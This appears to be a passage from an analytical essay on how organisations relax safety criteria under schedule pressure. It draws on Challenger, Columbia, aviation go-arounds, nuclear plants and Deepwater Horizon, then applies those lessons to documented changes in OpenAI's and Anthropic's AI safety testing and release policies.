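The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered another explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes. She called it the normalisation of deviance. Engineers and managers found a departure from the design, studied it and decided that the risk was acceptable. The next departure then seemed normal by comparison. In Vaughan's account, people mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed the joint was safe enough.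 By January 1986 they had spent years redefining acceptable risk, so they could launch without knowingly breaking a rule.

The two explanations make different predictions. If schedule pressure was the main cause, standards should have loosened when the schedule tightened, and managers should have bent other rules for the same reason. If normalisation was the main cause, managers should have begun accepting damage before the schedule became so crowded, and believed the technical reasons they gave.

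The early record supports Vaughan's account. NASA accepted the first erosion four years before the launch, after a year with only two flights. It kept using the same joint through quiet and busy periods, and managers repeatedly wrote down why they considered it safe. On the day before the accident, managers enforced the written crosswind limit despite the delays, yet managers accepted a hazard that had no written limit and that they had come to regard as familiar. This comparison is imperfect because a different group of managers called off the launch on the 27th. NASA had also been under pressure to cut costs since it chose the design in 1973, so the early years were not free of pressure.

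Normalisation explains the reversal on the final night less well, because Thiokol's engineers no longer accepted the anomaly. Robert Ebeling, who managed the assembly of the motors, already thought the company should stop shipping them. The first recommendation that night was unanimous as far as Boisjoly knew, and it changed within half an hour without new measurements. The most obvious change was the customer's reaction. Vaughan replies that Marshall was applying its usual standard, which required numbers, and that the engineers' case did not meet it. But Lund and Boisjoly both testified that Thiokol usually had to show that a launch was safe, and that night had to show that it was unsafe. Years of accepted damage had made launching the default, and Marshall's pressure then made it harder for Thiokol to insist on an exception.

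The House committee similarly concluded that the fundamental problem was several years of poor technical decisions, not the failure to pass on a warning, though it also blamed the flight rate. It noted that information about the joint had reached every level of management but that nobody had suggested grounding the Shuttle.

### Columbia and the February 2004 date

The loss of the Shuttle Columbia on 1 February 2003 raised the same question. During launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and all seven crew members died. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable images, although the original requirements did not allow it. Managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, and the Board drew on Vaughan's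 work to explain why.

NASA had also set itself a firm deadline of 19 February 2004 to launch Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. Some managers had a screensaver that counted down to that date. The Board found that the schedule had no margin, and that the flights planned for its last five months would have needed about as much preparation work as those just before the Challenger accident.

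The Board wrote that the countdown to this date may have begun to influence decisions, including those to keep flying after a foam strike in October 2002 and not to class that strike as a serious anomaly. It was more certain that, during Columbia's flight, managers worried about how the foam strike on Columbia might affect the launch schedule. Columbia was on a science mission that did not visit the station, so any pressure came from later flights. If managers had treated the strike as dangerous, they might have had to delay those flights until engineers understood the foam.

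Engineers again bore the burden of proof. The Board observed that they had to show that the situation was unsafe, when normally someone would have to show that it was safe. They needed images of the wing to make their case, but managers did not pursue the requests and so went without evidence that could have changed their minds.

### Windows that space agencies let pass

NASA has also held to its conditions when the window was much narrower than any in AI. InSight, a lander built to study the interior of Mars, had a launch window of less than four weeks in March 2016. Its main instrument, a seismometer whose construction the French space agency led, needed a near-perfect vacuum around its sensors. Engineers repaired a leak in the vacuum container, but it leaked again in a cold test in December 2015, and NASA called off the launch the next day.

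Waiting 26 months for the next launch window added about $154 million to InSight's $675 million budget. NASA redesigned the seismometer's container, launched the mission in May 2018, and recorded more than a thousand marsquakes with the instrument.

ExoMars, a European and Russian project to land a rover on Mars, missed its launch window in the summer of 2020. Its parachutes had torn in two high-altitude tests in 2019, and the team had not completed new tests. The software and electronics also needed more testing, and the pandemic was beginning to restrict travel. In March 2020 the heads of the two space agencies moved the launch to 2022. Russia then invaded Ukraine, Europe ended the cooperation, and the rover's launch slipped to 2028 at the earliest. Postponing a launch by two years can therefore delay a project far longer than the people deciding expect.

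In a more recent case, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two NASA astronauts to the space station in June 2024 on a test flight that was meant to last about eight days. Helium leaked from its propulsion system, and five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters failed during the approach, although four later recovered. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the astronauts home safely. NASA's managers were not convinced they understood the thrusters well enough, and in August the agency's head, Bill Nelson, announced that Starliner would return empty. It landed safely in September. The astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after more than nine months in space.

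Starliner's safe landing does not show that NASA was wrong to return it without its crew, just as six safe Shuttle flights did not show that the O-rings were sound. NASA had been less strict earlier, when it launched the capsule with a small helium leak that it knew about and considered manageable.

### Differences between the two groups

| Case | How visible the fault was | What people had to prove | Alternative | Who could say no |
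| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Challenger | Known from earlier flights, but hard to quantify | That the launch was unsafe | Wait hours or days | Thiokol, which withdrew its objection, and senior officials, whom nobody told |
| Columbia | Cameras filmed the strike, but nobody inspected the wing | That the strike was dangerous | Get images; a repair or rescue was uncertain | The managers running the mission |
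| InSight | The instrument failed a test | That it held its vacuum | Wait 26 months | NASA's head of science |
| ExoMars | Parachutes tore in tests | That they would work | Wait about two years | The heads of two agencies |
| Starliner | Thrusters failed in flight | That the return was safe | Use another capsule | NASA's senior managers |

Challenger launched when it could have waited a few hours or days, and InSight was postponed even though that meant waiting more than two years. The length of the wait therefore does not explain the different decisions. A long delay may even help, because the decision has to go to senior officials, who then learn of the failed test. On Challenger, a middle manager could treat the doubt as settled and leave it out of a telephone call.

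In the three cases where the agencies held back, they required evidence that the equipment worked before going ahead. For InSight and ExoMars, that evidence was also easy to recognise, since a container either holds its vacuum or leaks. Starliner is the more useful comparison because NASA and Boeing disagreed about uncertain evidence, and NASA treated the uncertainty as a reason not to bring the crew home in the capsule.

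InSight and ExoMars are weaker evidence about safety than they first appear. Launching InSight on time with a leaking seismometer would have ruined the mission for the people who wanted to launch it, but it would not have endangered anyone. By contrast, an AI developer that releases a model with a weak misuse filter still has a product to sell, and much of any harm falls on others.

The two Jupiter missions planned for May 1986 came closer to that conflict, because the planetary window competed with crew safety. Each Shuttle was to carry a Centaur, a rocket stage with volatile fuel, in its cargo bay. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had granted several safety waivers for the Centaur and was considering more. Because of the rush to launch, NASA had also left out safety improvements planned for a military version. After the Challenger accident, it set aside more than $75 million for changes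 to the two vehicles, including those improvements. The missions did not fly that May, so nobody knows whether the last safety review would have stopped them.

These few selected cases cannot show how often people relax criteria under pressure. Challenger and Columbia are well known because they ended in disaster, and InSight and ExoMars because the agencies announced the delays. When managers loosen a condition and nothing goes wrong, there is rarely an investigation. The six Shuttle flights that Mulloy cleared by waiver before Challenger all returned safely, and they are well documented only because the loss of Challenger was investigated.

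## Handling a condition that is not met: waivers, retests and reinterpretation

When a release condition is not met, the people in charge can stop the release, fix the fault and test again, add a measure that compensates for it, grant a waiver, or decide that the result was not a failure. Any of these can be the right choice, so a reviewer has to look at how they used the one they chose.

| Choice | When it is sound | How misuse shows |
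| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | Waiting is safer than going ahead | The condition often fails, but people almost never stop |
| Fix and retest | Someone found the cause and repaired it | A later attempt passes, and nobody can say what changed |
| Add a compensating measure | It lowers the same risk by about as much | It lowers a different risk, or nobody has tested it |
| Grant a waiver | The risk is small, understood and brief | The same waiver comes back for every release |
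| Reinterpret the result | The new reading survives a check that could have refuted it | The explanation appears after the failure, and nobody checks it |

People can also ignore a failed condition and proceed without a waiver or an argument. Airlines record data on ordinary flights, so analysts can count how often crews do this on flights that end safely.

### Airline pilots who land anyway

By a set height, an airliner coming in to land must have its wheels and flaps in position, be lined up with the runway, and have its speed, thrust and rate of descent within limits. If any of these conditions is not met, the approach is "unstable", and most airlines require a go-around, in which the crew climb away and try again. Older guidelines from the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation set the height at 1,000 feet above the airport when pilots are flying by instruments and 500 feet in clear weather.

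Flight crews mostly ignore the rule that they must go around if an approach is unstable. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that 3.5 to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95 to 97% of those to a landing. The rate is uncertain because the figures come largely from conference papers, and many airlines' monitoring software reports an approach only if it breaks more than one limit. But companies that track their own rates gave similar figures off the record.

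To find out why pilots land from unstable approaches, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots about a recent one. On a scale from 1 to 6, those who had landed rated the risk at about 2.4, compared with 4.2 or more for those who had gone around (abandoned the landing). Fewer than half of those who landed had discussed going around, and fewer than half said their company reprimands pilots for landing this way. In hindsight, those who landed tended to think they should have gone around.

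Some of these pilots had experienced both outcomes, and the researchers randomly assigned them to describe one or the other. Even so, 27% of the pilots describing a go-around were based in Asia, compared with 14% of those describing a landing, and the landing group was more than twice as large. The comparison is therefore weaker than a proper experiment. The pilots who went around had also encountered wind shear and contaminated runways more often, so they were partly responding to real danger.

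Airline managers knew little about the problem. In a separate survey of 128 managers, only 42% estimated how often their own crews obeyed the rule. Their average estimate was 34%, more than ten times the industry figure.

### Whether an over-strict gate teaches people to ignore it

Blajev and Curtis argue that pilots disobey the rule on unstable approaches partly because its criteria are unrealistic. Pilots in the survey thought that an aircraft should be on the correct path by about 800 feet, but that they could still correct its speed and descent at about 500 feet. The guidelines also seemed inconsistent because they let a pilot circling to land line up with the runway as late as 300 feet. Unstable approaches usually end in a normal landing, so pilots come to believe from experience that the rule is too cautious. Deviance became normal at NASA in the same way.

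But in the survey's partly randomised comparison, pilots who went around and pilots who landed agreed with their company's policy almost equally, at 4.29 and 4.24 out of 6. Doubts about the policy therefore don't explain who obeyed it. A couple of airlines reported compliance near 100%. Their criteria may have been more lenient than other airlines', but if they were similar, strictness alone cannot explain why almost everyone else ignored the gate. Curtis told Premium on Safety (2020) that both groups of pilots found the criteria unrealistic and made their own decisions because they knew there was little oversight. Weak oversight seems at least as important a cause of noncompliance as strict criteria.

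The gate also identifies real danger. About 48% of landings in which an aircraft ran off the runway followed an unstable approach. If 4% of approaches are unstable, the risk after an unstable approach, relative to a stable one, is:

(0.48 ÷ 0.04) ÷ (0.52 ÷ 0.96) = about 22 times

The estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different datasets, which may define "unstable" differently. It also averages over severe and trivial breaches. A crew slightly above the speed limit on a long, dry runway may be right that the danger is small, even though the gate is useful overall.

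Blajev and Curtis propose setting the target and the limit at different heights. The crew would check the wheels and flaps at 1,000 feet and aim to have everything stable by 500 feet. They could continue below 500 feet if they still had time to correct the problem, but if anything was wrong at 300 feet, they would have to abandon the landing and climb. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute, about twice the normal rate, with its engines idling may need eight seconds to regain enough power to climb. It would fall 200 feet in that time (1,500 ÷ 60 × 8), leaving 100 feet to spare.

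The change could also prevent some accidents by avoiding unnecessary go-arounds, since crews report a potentially hazardous outcome in one go-around out of ten. In simulator tests, Zaal and Campbell found that touchdowns were similar whether the approach began from 300 or 500 feet, though some weather conditions might call for different limits. Such evidence makes the proposal a revision rather than a relaxation. Widespread disobedience alone would not be enough, because it reflects pilots' beliefs about the risk, which may be wrong.

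Air Canada later tried a similar system, with a target at 500 feet and a limit at 200, and reported a 74% drop in unstable approaches that continued to landing. Part of the drop may come from a change in counting, if an approach that becomes stable between 500 and 200 feet no longer breaks the rule. The airline also changed its cockpit procedures, and the pandemic disrupted air traffic during the trial.

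An AI developer could likewise set a demanding target and a separate limit that it always enforces. The developer needs evidence for both numbers before a model fails. Otherwise, it could relabel the limit a "target" as soon as the limit became inconvenient.

### Late flights and plan continuation

Plan continuation is the tendency to stick to a plan after conditions have changed so much that one would no longer choose it. Pilots call it "press-on-itis". A task force identified it in 42% of 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing, but these cases alone can't show whether running late makes plan continuation more common.

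*An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft* (Rhoda and Pawlak, 1999) matched radar tracks of aircraft arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth with storm data from nine days in 1997. A flight counted as late if it had taken at least 15 minutes longer than scheduled to reach the edge of the radar's range. Late flights went into heavy weather in 39 of 77 encounters (51%), compared with 79 of 531 (15%) for other flights.

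Those totals don't fit the rest of the data. Subtracting the heavy-weather encounters more than 25 km from the airport leaves 397 closer in, but elsewhere Rhoda and Pawlak count only 271. Their separate comparison for encounters beyond 25 km is safer to use. In it, late flights went into the storm 39% of the time and other flights 18%.

Lateness may not have caused even this smaller difference. The storms that delayed a flight may also have left fewer gaps to fly through, and an aircraft that has been in the air longer has less fuel for a detour. Crews were also more willing to enter a storm if another aircraft had used the same route within ten minutes (56% compared with 26%), and almost all flew through storms close to the airport. Both patterns fit plan continuation, but crews can also learn about the route from a safe flight ahead, and a pilot near the runway has less room to turn. These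 crews were not necessarily breaking a rule, since the threshold for heavy weather was only a rule of thumb that controllers used to predict when pilots would turn away.

In the Foundation's survey, pilots who had landed from unstable approaches rated the influence of commercial pressure, such as schedules and passengers' connections, on their decision at only about 1.6 out of 4. They may have been right, or they may not have noticed the pressure. Asking staff whether a launch date affected their judgment is therefore a weak check. Comparing their decisions on late projects with those on on-time projects would be more informative.

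### Fixed repair times at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants leave less to the judgment of the people on shift. Each plant's operating licence contains "limiting conditions for operation", which specify the minimum equipment and performance needed to run the reactor. The licence also sets out what operators must do if a condition is not met, and how long they have to do it.

A nuclear plant typically has two independent sets of emergency cooling pumps. If one set fails, operators usually have 72 hours to repair it. If they can't, they must shut down the reactor within another six hours and then cool it. If both sets fail, they normally have to begin shutting down within an hour. Engineers and regulators set these time limits in advance, based on how much protection remains.

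A short repair period adds little risk. Suppose losing one set of pumps raises the chance of reactor damage from 1 in 100,000 per year to 1 in 10,000. Running the reactor like this for three days adds about 0.7 in a million to the chance of damage. Running it for a year with the same fault adds 90 in a million, about 120 times as much.

Operators who can't finish a repair in time can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to let them run a little longer, but they must explain in writing why this would not increase the risk to the public. The NRC publishes its decisions, so outsiders can see how often it grants extra time. Operators can still misuse the system by repeatedly patching up the same pump, which gives them a new 72 hours each time. They must also test the equipment before relying on it again, though if it passes without a repair, that may just be luck.

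A repair deadline suits an AI model that is already in use. If a misuse filter stops working, the developer could have 72 hours to restore it before having to switch off the affected functions. A model awaiting release doesn't need a repair deadline, because the developer can delay the release until the filter works.

### How Davis-Besse ran past its inspection date

In 2001, inspectors at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the nozzles, the metal tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would escape. In August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

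NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year, but the agency never issued it. Instead, it accepted a compromise shutdown date of 16 February. In return, FirstEnergy agreed to run the reactor slightly cooler, which slows cracking, and to assign an extra operator to the emergency cooling system.

Davis-Besse's licence prohibited any leak through the reactor's pressure boundary, which includes the nozzles, and required operators to begin a shutdown within hours of finding one. Inspections at similar plants had found cracked nozzles, but nobody had confirmed a leak at Davis-Besse, so the shutdown requirement never took effect. The compromise worked like a waiver, though it was not formally one, because it let the plant run while the NRC seriously doubted that the plant met this condition.

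After the February shutdown, inspectors found cracks all the way through three nozzles. During repairs in March, workers discovered that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch (1 cm) thick still held back the coolant, at a pressure of more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. FirstEnergy's extra measures dealt with cracks and accident response, and did nothing to stop this corrosion.

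In December 2002, the NRC's inspector general concluded that a desire to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy had largely driven the agency's decision. He also found that the NRC appeared to have informally adopted an unreasonably high standard, requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut down a plant. Its own rules allowed a shutdown if it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. Challenger's engineers had faced the same reversal of the burden of proof. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the criticism and maintained that the staff had based their decision on safety.

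The NRC also relied on false information. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that its employees had knowingly misled the agency while arguing for the delay, and agreed to pay $28 million. Photographs from the refuelling in 2000 had shown rust-coloured deposits running down from the lid. NRC staff might have decided differently if they had known how bad the corrosion was, so the case doesn't show that they would have accepted the actual risk.

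The extra 47 days probably made little difference to the hole, which had been growing for years. FirstEnergy's failure to clean and inspect the lid properly at earlier refuellings did far more harm. But the company kept to the agreed date, so it found the hole about six weeks earlier than it would have under its own plan.

### The failed test on Deepwater Horizon

Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig that BP leased from Transocean. On 20 April 2010, gas escaped from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing 11 people. A presidential commission reported on the accident in January 2011, and its chief counsel published a more detailed account the following month.

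Before leaving the well, the crew planned to replace the heavy drilling fluid in its upper part with seawater, which is lighter and would hold back less pressure from the oil and gas below. They first had to know whether the cement at the bottom had sealed the well. In a negative-pressure test, the crew reduce the pressure inside the well. If the seal is good, the pressure then stays at zero and nothing flows.

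The crew released the pressure in the drill pipe several times, and each time it rose again, eventually to 1,400 pounds per square inch. They then checked the kill line, a second pipe connected to the same well, where the pressure was zero and nothing flowed for 30 minutes. The two pipes should have shown the same pressure. According to surviving BP staff, a Transocean supervisor attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", in which fluid above a rubber seal pressed down on it and raised the pressure in the drill pipe. At about 8 p.m., less than two hours before the explosion, the crew accepted the reading of zero and declared the test a success.

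Experts consulted by the commission dismissed the bladder explanation. More likely, something had blocked the kill line, perhaps the thick fluid BP had pumped down beforehand. BP had made that fluid from leftover material, which it then did not have to dispose of on land.

The test was easy to reinterpret because nobody had clearly defined a pass. Federal regulations did not require the test, and neither they nor written industry standards explained how to run it or interpret the results. BP also did not require rig staff to consult engineers on shore about a confusing result. The crew repeated the test and checked a different pipe, but never resolved the contradiction between the two readings.

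The well was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. The rig cost BP about $500,000 a day to lease, or roughly $1 million a day with other expenses. The commission found that, "whether purposeful or not", many of the decisions that increased the risk had clearly saved the companies time and money. Its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, had said in November 2010 that his team had seen no case of anyone consciously choosing money over safety.

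Other official findings were harsher. In September 2011 a joint investigation by the Coast Guard and the offshore drilling regulator concluded that BP's decisions to save money or time, without considering what could go wrong, had contributed to the blowout. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent and wrote that the company had made several of its decisions mainly to save time and money.

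Schedule pressure explains the shortcuts in the well's design and preparation better than it explains the misread test. The crew spent about three hours on the test, which doesn't suggest they were rushing. BP's financial interests don't explain the decision to accept the result either. Another day of checks would have cost about $1 million, and the accident eventually cost BP about $65 billion, so the checks would have been worthwhile for BP if they had more than a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing the blowout. With a reading of 1,400 where there should have been zero, the chance was surely higher than that. The crew seem to have believed the well was sealed, so making a company pay for the harm it causes would not have been enough to prevent this mistake.

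### The terms of a sound waiver

If a strict gate has no waiver procedure, people have a reason to ignore a failed condition or explain it away instead of recording it. The cases above suggest five terms that would make a waiver procedure hard to abuse.

Whoever asks for the waiver should write a hazard analysis before the decision. It should explain what could go wrong if the worrying result is correct, what evidence suggests the result is wrong, and who supplied that evidence. Having to explain in writing why two pipes in the same well showed different pressures might have made the Deepwater Horizon crew see that they had no good answer. At Davis-Besse, the NRC issued its full technical justification a year after the decision. Doubts that remain after the analysis should count against the waiver. Otherwise, the engineers will again have to prove that something is unsafe.

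A compensating measure has to reduce the hazard that the failed condition was meant to control. Suppose an AI model's misuse filter fails in long conversations about dangerous viruses. Blocking long conversations on that subject might help, but better protection for the model's weights would not. Someone should test the block before the release, because without a test there is no evidence that it reduces the hazard.

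The waiver also needs an expiry date with an automatic consequence, as in the nuclear repair rules. For example, if the developer has not repaired the filter after 30 days, access to the affected functions ends unless someone approves a new waiver based on new evidence. This works only if the developer can withdraw access. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so the waiver's expiry would not end access. The company should not grant a waiver for a serious hazard in such a release.

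The person who approves the waiver should not be responsible for the schedule. The Shuttle's booster manager kept waiving a launch constraint he had imposed himself. But the NRC was not responsible for Davis-Besse's schedule, and its inspector general still found that FirstEnergy's costs had influenced the agency. The approver should therefore decide only whether the risk is acceptable, without seeing estimates of what a delay would cost. If executives want to argue that the benefits justify a higher risk, they should have to do so openly and under their own names.

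A developer can agree on some exceptions in advance. Blajev and Curtis give the example of a rule that pilots must go around if they have not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. An airline might allow ten seconds if the runway is dry and longer than needed by a set margin, and the crew agree to this before they descend. The exception depends on the danger, not on how late the flight is. Similarly, an AI developer could decide before testing that a weaker filter is acceptable for a small group of vetted users.

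The developer should publish how many waivers it grants and for which conditions. If disclosing a weakness would help attackers, it can publish the number immediately and the details after the weakness is fixed. Several waivers for the same condition would suggest that the condition is too strict or that the safeguard doesn't work, and the developer should find out which before the next release. The count should also include every failed result that reviewers later reinterpreted as a pass, because otherwise the developer could report no waivers by reinterpreting its failures.

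## Recognising relaxed criteria in AI releases

No public inquiry has reconstructed an AI release decision as commissions did for the Challenger launch and the Deepwater Horizon pressure test, so outsiders have to work from policy documents, dates and what employees tell reporters. This evidence is often enough to show that a condition became easier to meet, but it seldom shows that a launch date was the reason, because a company can edit its policy and release a model in the same week for unrelated reasons.

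The table lists seven documented changes. The last column uses the forms of relaxation introduced earlier.

| Change | Before | After | Gap before release | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Tests for catastrophic risk, with no reported minimum length | The same tests in one week | Short, but not published | Shortened test |
| o3 tests, 2025 | Six months of testing for GPT-4 | Days | Days | Shortened test |
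| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Safeguards depend on the model's danger | They may also depend on what a rival does | No known release used it | Lowered threshold |
| Anthropic's ASL-4 promise, March 2025 | Define tests for the next danger level in advance | No such promise | 52 days | Narrowed scope |
| Anthropic's protection against insiders, May 2025 | Few insiders excluded | Many more excluded | 8 days | Narrowed scope |
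| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, February 2026 | Protection against misalignment for models rated High in cybersecurity | Only if the model can also act alone for long periods | Not published | Reinterpreted condition |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are missing | Pause only with a significant lead | No single release | Narrowed scope |

### GPT-4o and a launch date set before the tests

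The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its original Preparedness Framework. According to three people quoted in a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal reprinted, some of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet the launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. The company invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Testers did the evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said.

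OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the launch had been stressful but the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed".

He also described how the team had prepared. In April he and senior executives agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to review the results.

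The fallback plan was a good idea. OpenAI could have kept its launch date even after a bad result, so staff had less reason to explain one away, much as FDA reviewers can meet a deadline by refusing a drug. But the plan depended on finding the problem within a week and on the advisory group having time to recognise it. As the team member described the plan, only an alarming result would have triggered it, so an inconclusive one might not have been enough.

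There is good evidence here that the release date caused the change, because the date was set first and OpenAI's own representative agreed that it squeezed the tests. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February 2024, described a wider pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke a written condition, since the article mentions no minimum testing time. No one knows whether a longer test would have found a problem, and even the employees who complained expected the model to pass.

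### From months of testing to days

*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes a Financial Times report of 11 April 2025 in which eight people familiar with the process said OpenAI had given testers just days to evaluate its newest models. GPT-4 had undergone six months of tests, while testers of the new o3 model had days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI released o3 five days after the report.

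OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

How much the lost time matters depends on how much faster the new tests are. Suppose testers working for 26 weeks would have a 90% chance of finding a particular dangerous ability, and that they are equally likely to find it in any week. In one week their chance is:

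1 − 0.1^(1/26) = 8.5%

Automated tests would have to search 26 times as fast to make up the difference. That seems possible for large sets of written questions but less likely for experts trying to invent new attacks, and no software can speed up a laboratory experiment with living cells that much. The comparison with GPT-4 also favours critics, because some of its six months of testing presumably went on designing tests that later teams could reuse.

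OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires automated tests for every covered model. Slower evaluations, such as attacks by human experts and laboratory studies, happen if the Safety Advisory Group requests them. OpenAI cited more frequent releases as a reason for relying on automation, so the pace of release influenced the design of the tests, even where no particular launch date did.

The Financial Times' sources also objected that OpenAI tested intermediate versions of its models and then kept developing them. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the tested versions were nearly identical to the final ones. That may be true, but it needs to be checked separately whenever a test result might not hold for the later version.

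OpenAI had earlier committed to tests that included fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of data. An attacker could use fine-tuning to bring out dangerous abilities. According to The Decoder's summary, the company had done such tests only on older, less capable models. Four days after the Financial Times article, OpenAI published a framework that gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released". Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who was glad that the company had updated the framework but objected that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models and was "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

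OpenAI's argument is reasonable for people who can only query a model on its servers. They can't fine-tune it, and the framework requires a new assessment if the company later offers fine-tuning. But anyone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) tells testers to assume that theft is possible and to do at least basic fine-tuning. On the reported facts, OpenAI had stopped doing a test and then removed the requirement. That is a relaxed criterion unless OpenAI had new evidence that the test was unnecessary, and it published none with the change.

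A company can also avoid a condition by classifying a model as outside its scope. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists two OpenAI launches from early 2025 that came before their safety reports, the Deep Research tool on 2 February and GPT-4.1 on 14 April. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. One day later, it promised to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release". A company that decides which of its models count as frontier models can keep that promise while publishing less.

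### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The April 2025 framework also covers cases where another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI rigorously confirms that this has happened, it "could adjust" its own requirements for that kind of danger. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must stay "more protective than the other AI developer", with information to back that up.

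Goldman and Kahn report that Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, wrote in a LinkedIn message that "What really governs their decisions is competitive pressure—not safety". Goldman and Kahn make the policy change look larger than it was by contrasting it with the old policy, under which OpenAI would release nothing above "medium risk". That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the High and Critical levels now describe a model's abilities before safeguards.

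The third limit is weaker than it sounds, because almost any filter is more protective than a rival's if the rival has no safeguards. If every developer adopted the same clause, all of them could drop to just above the level of the least careful one. The main protection therefore has to come from the limit on overall risk, which depends on what counts as a meaningful increase. For example, if a rival's unprotected model creates a 1-in-100 chance of disaster each year, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add 1 in 1,000, that increase of a tenth might pass as small, but ten developers who all reasoned this way would double the risk.

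Rivals' conduct can also affect a decision when the clause is not invoked. The Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and none of the three limits applies to that judgment.

Anthropic had a similar exception, which predates OpenAI's but attracted less attention. A footnote in its 2025 policy, dating from March 2025 or earlier, says that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate it. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not promise to stay safer than the rival, and it could act before the rival had released anything.

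OpenAI does not seem to have written its clause because of a deadline. The clause appeared the day before the release of o3, but in the same document OpenAI says that even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, so no release needed the exception. Writing it in advance, with conditions, was also better than improvising one under pressure. However, the exception depends on what a competitor does, and a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's model safer. By contrast, an airline that allows a later touchdown on a long, dry runway has a reason to think the landing is safe.

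### Two edits before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards that are stricter for more dangerous models. ASL-3 applies to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025). The company had not established that the model was that dangerous, but applied the stronger safeguards because it could not rule this out.

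In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to work out the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. This would have required it to have tests for ASL-4 before Claude Opus 4, but it dropped the promise in version 2.1 of the policy, on 31 March 2025. According to the changelog, the promise added needless complexity because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

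The same version did add a description of a more dangerous model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4 but left the details of those safeguards for later. It now promised to describe them before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold. This is a real commitment, but it has a later deadline than the old one. The old promise mattered because Anthropic also has to check that a model released under ASL-3 does not need ASL-4, and vague tests weaken that check.

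Fifty-two days is a long gap, and nothing public connects this edit to the launch. Anthropic's announcement of the edit is easier to criticise. The entry for version 2.1 in the company's public policy history (Anthropic, 2026) describes "minor updates", including the new thresholds and a general commitment to re-examine them, but does not mention the promise the company had dropped. Readers have to find that in the changelog at the end of the policy itself.

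The second edit came eight days before the launch. ASL-3 requires strong protection against people who try to steal the model's weights. Before 14 May, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded from this requirement were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised ones. "Sophisticated" here covers anyone, regardless of skill, who has continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still lists "internal employees" among the potential thieves it covers, but a footnote now excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights.

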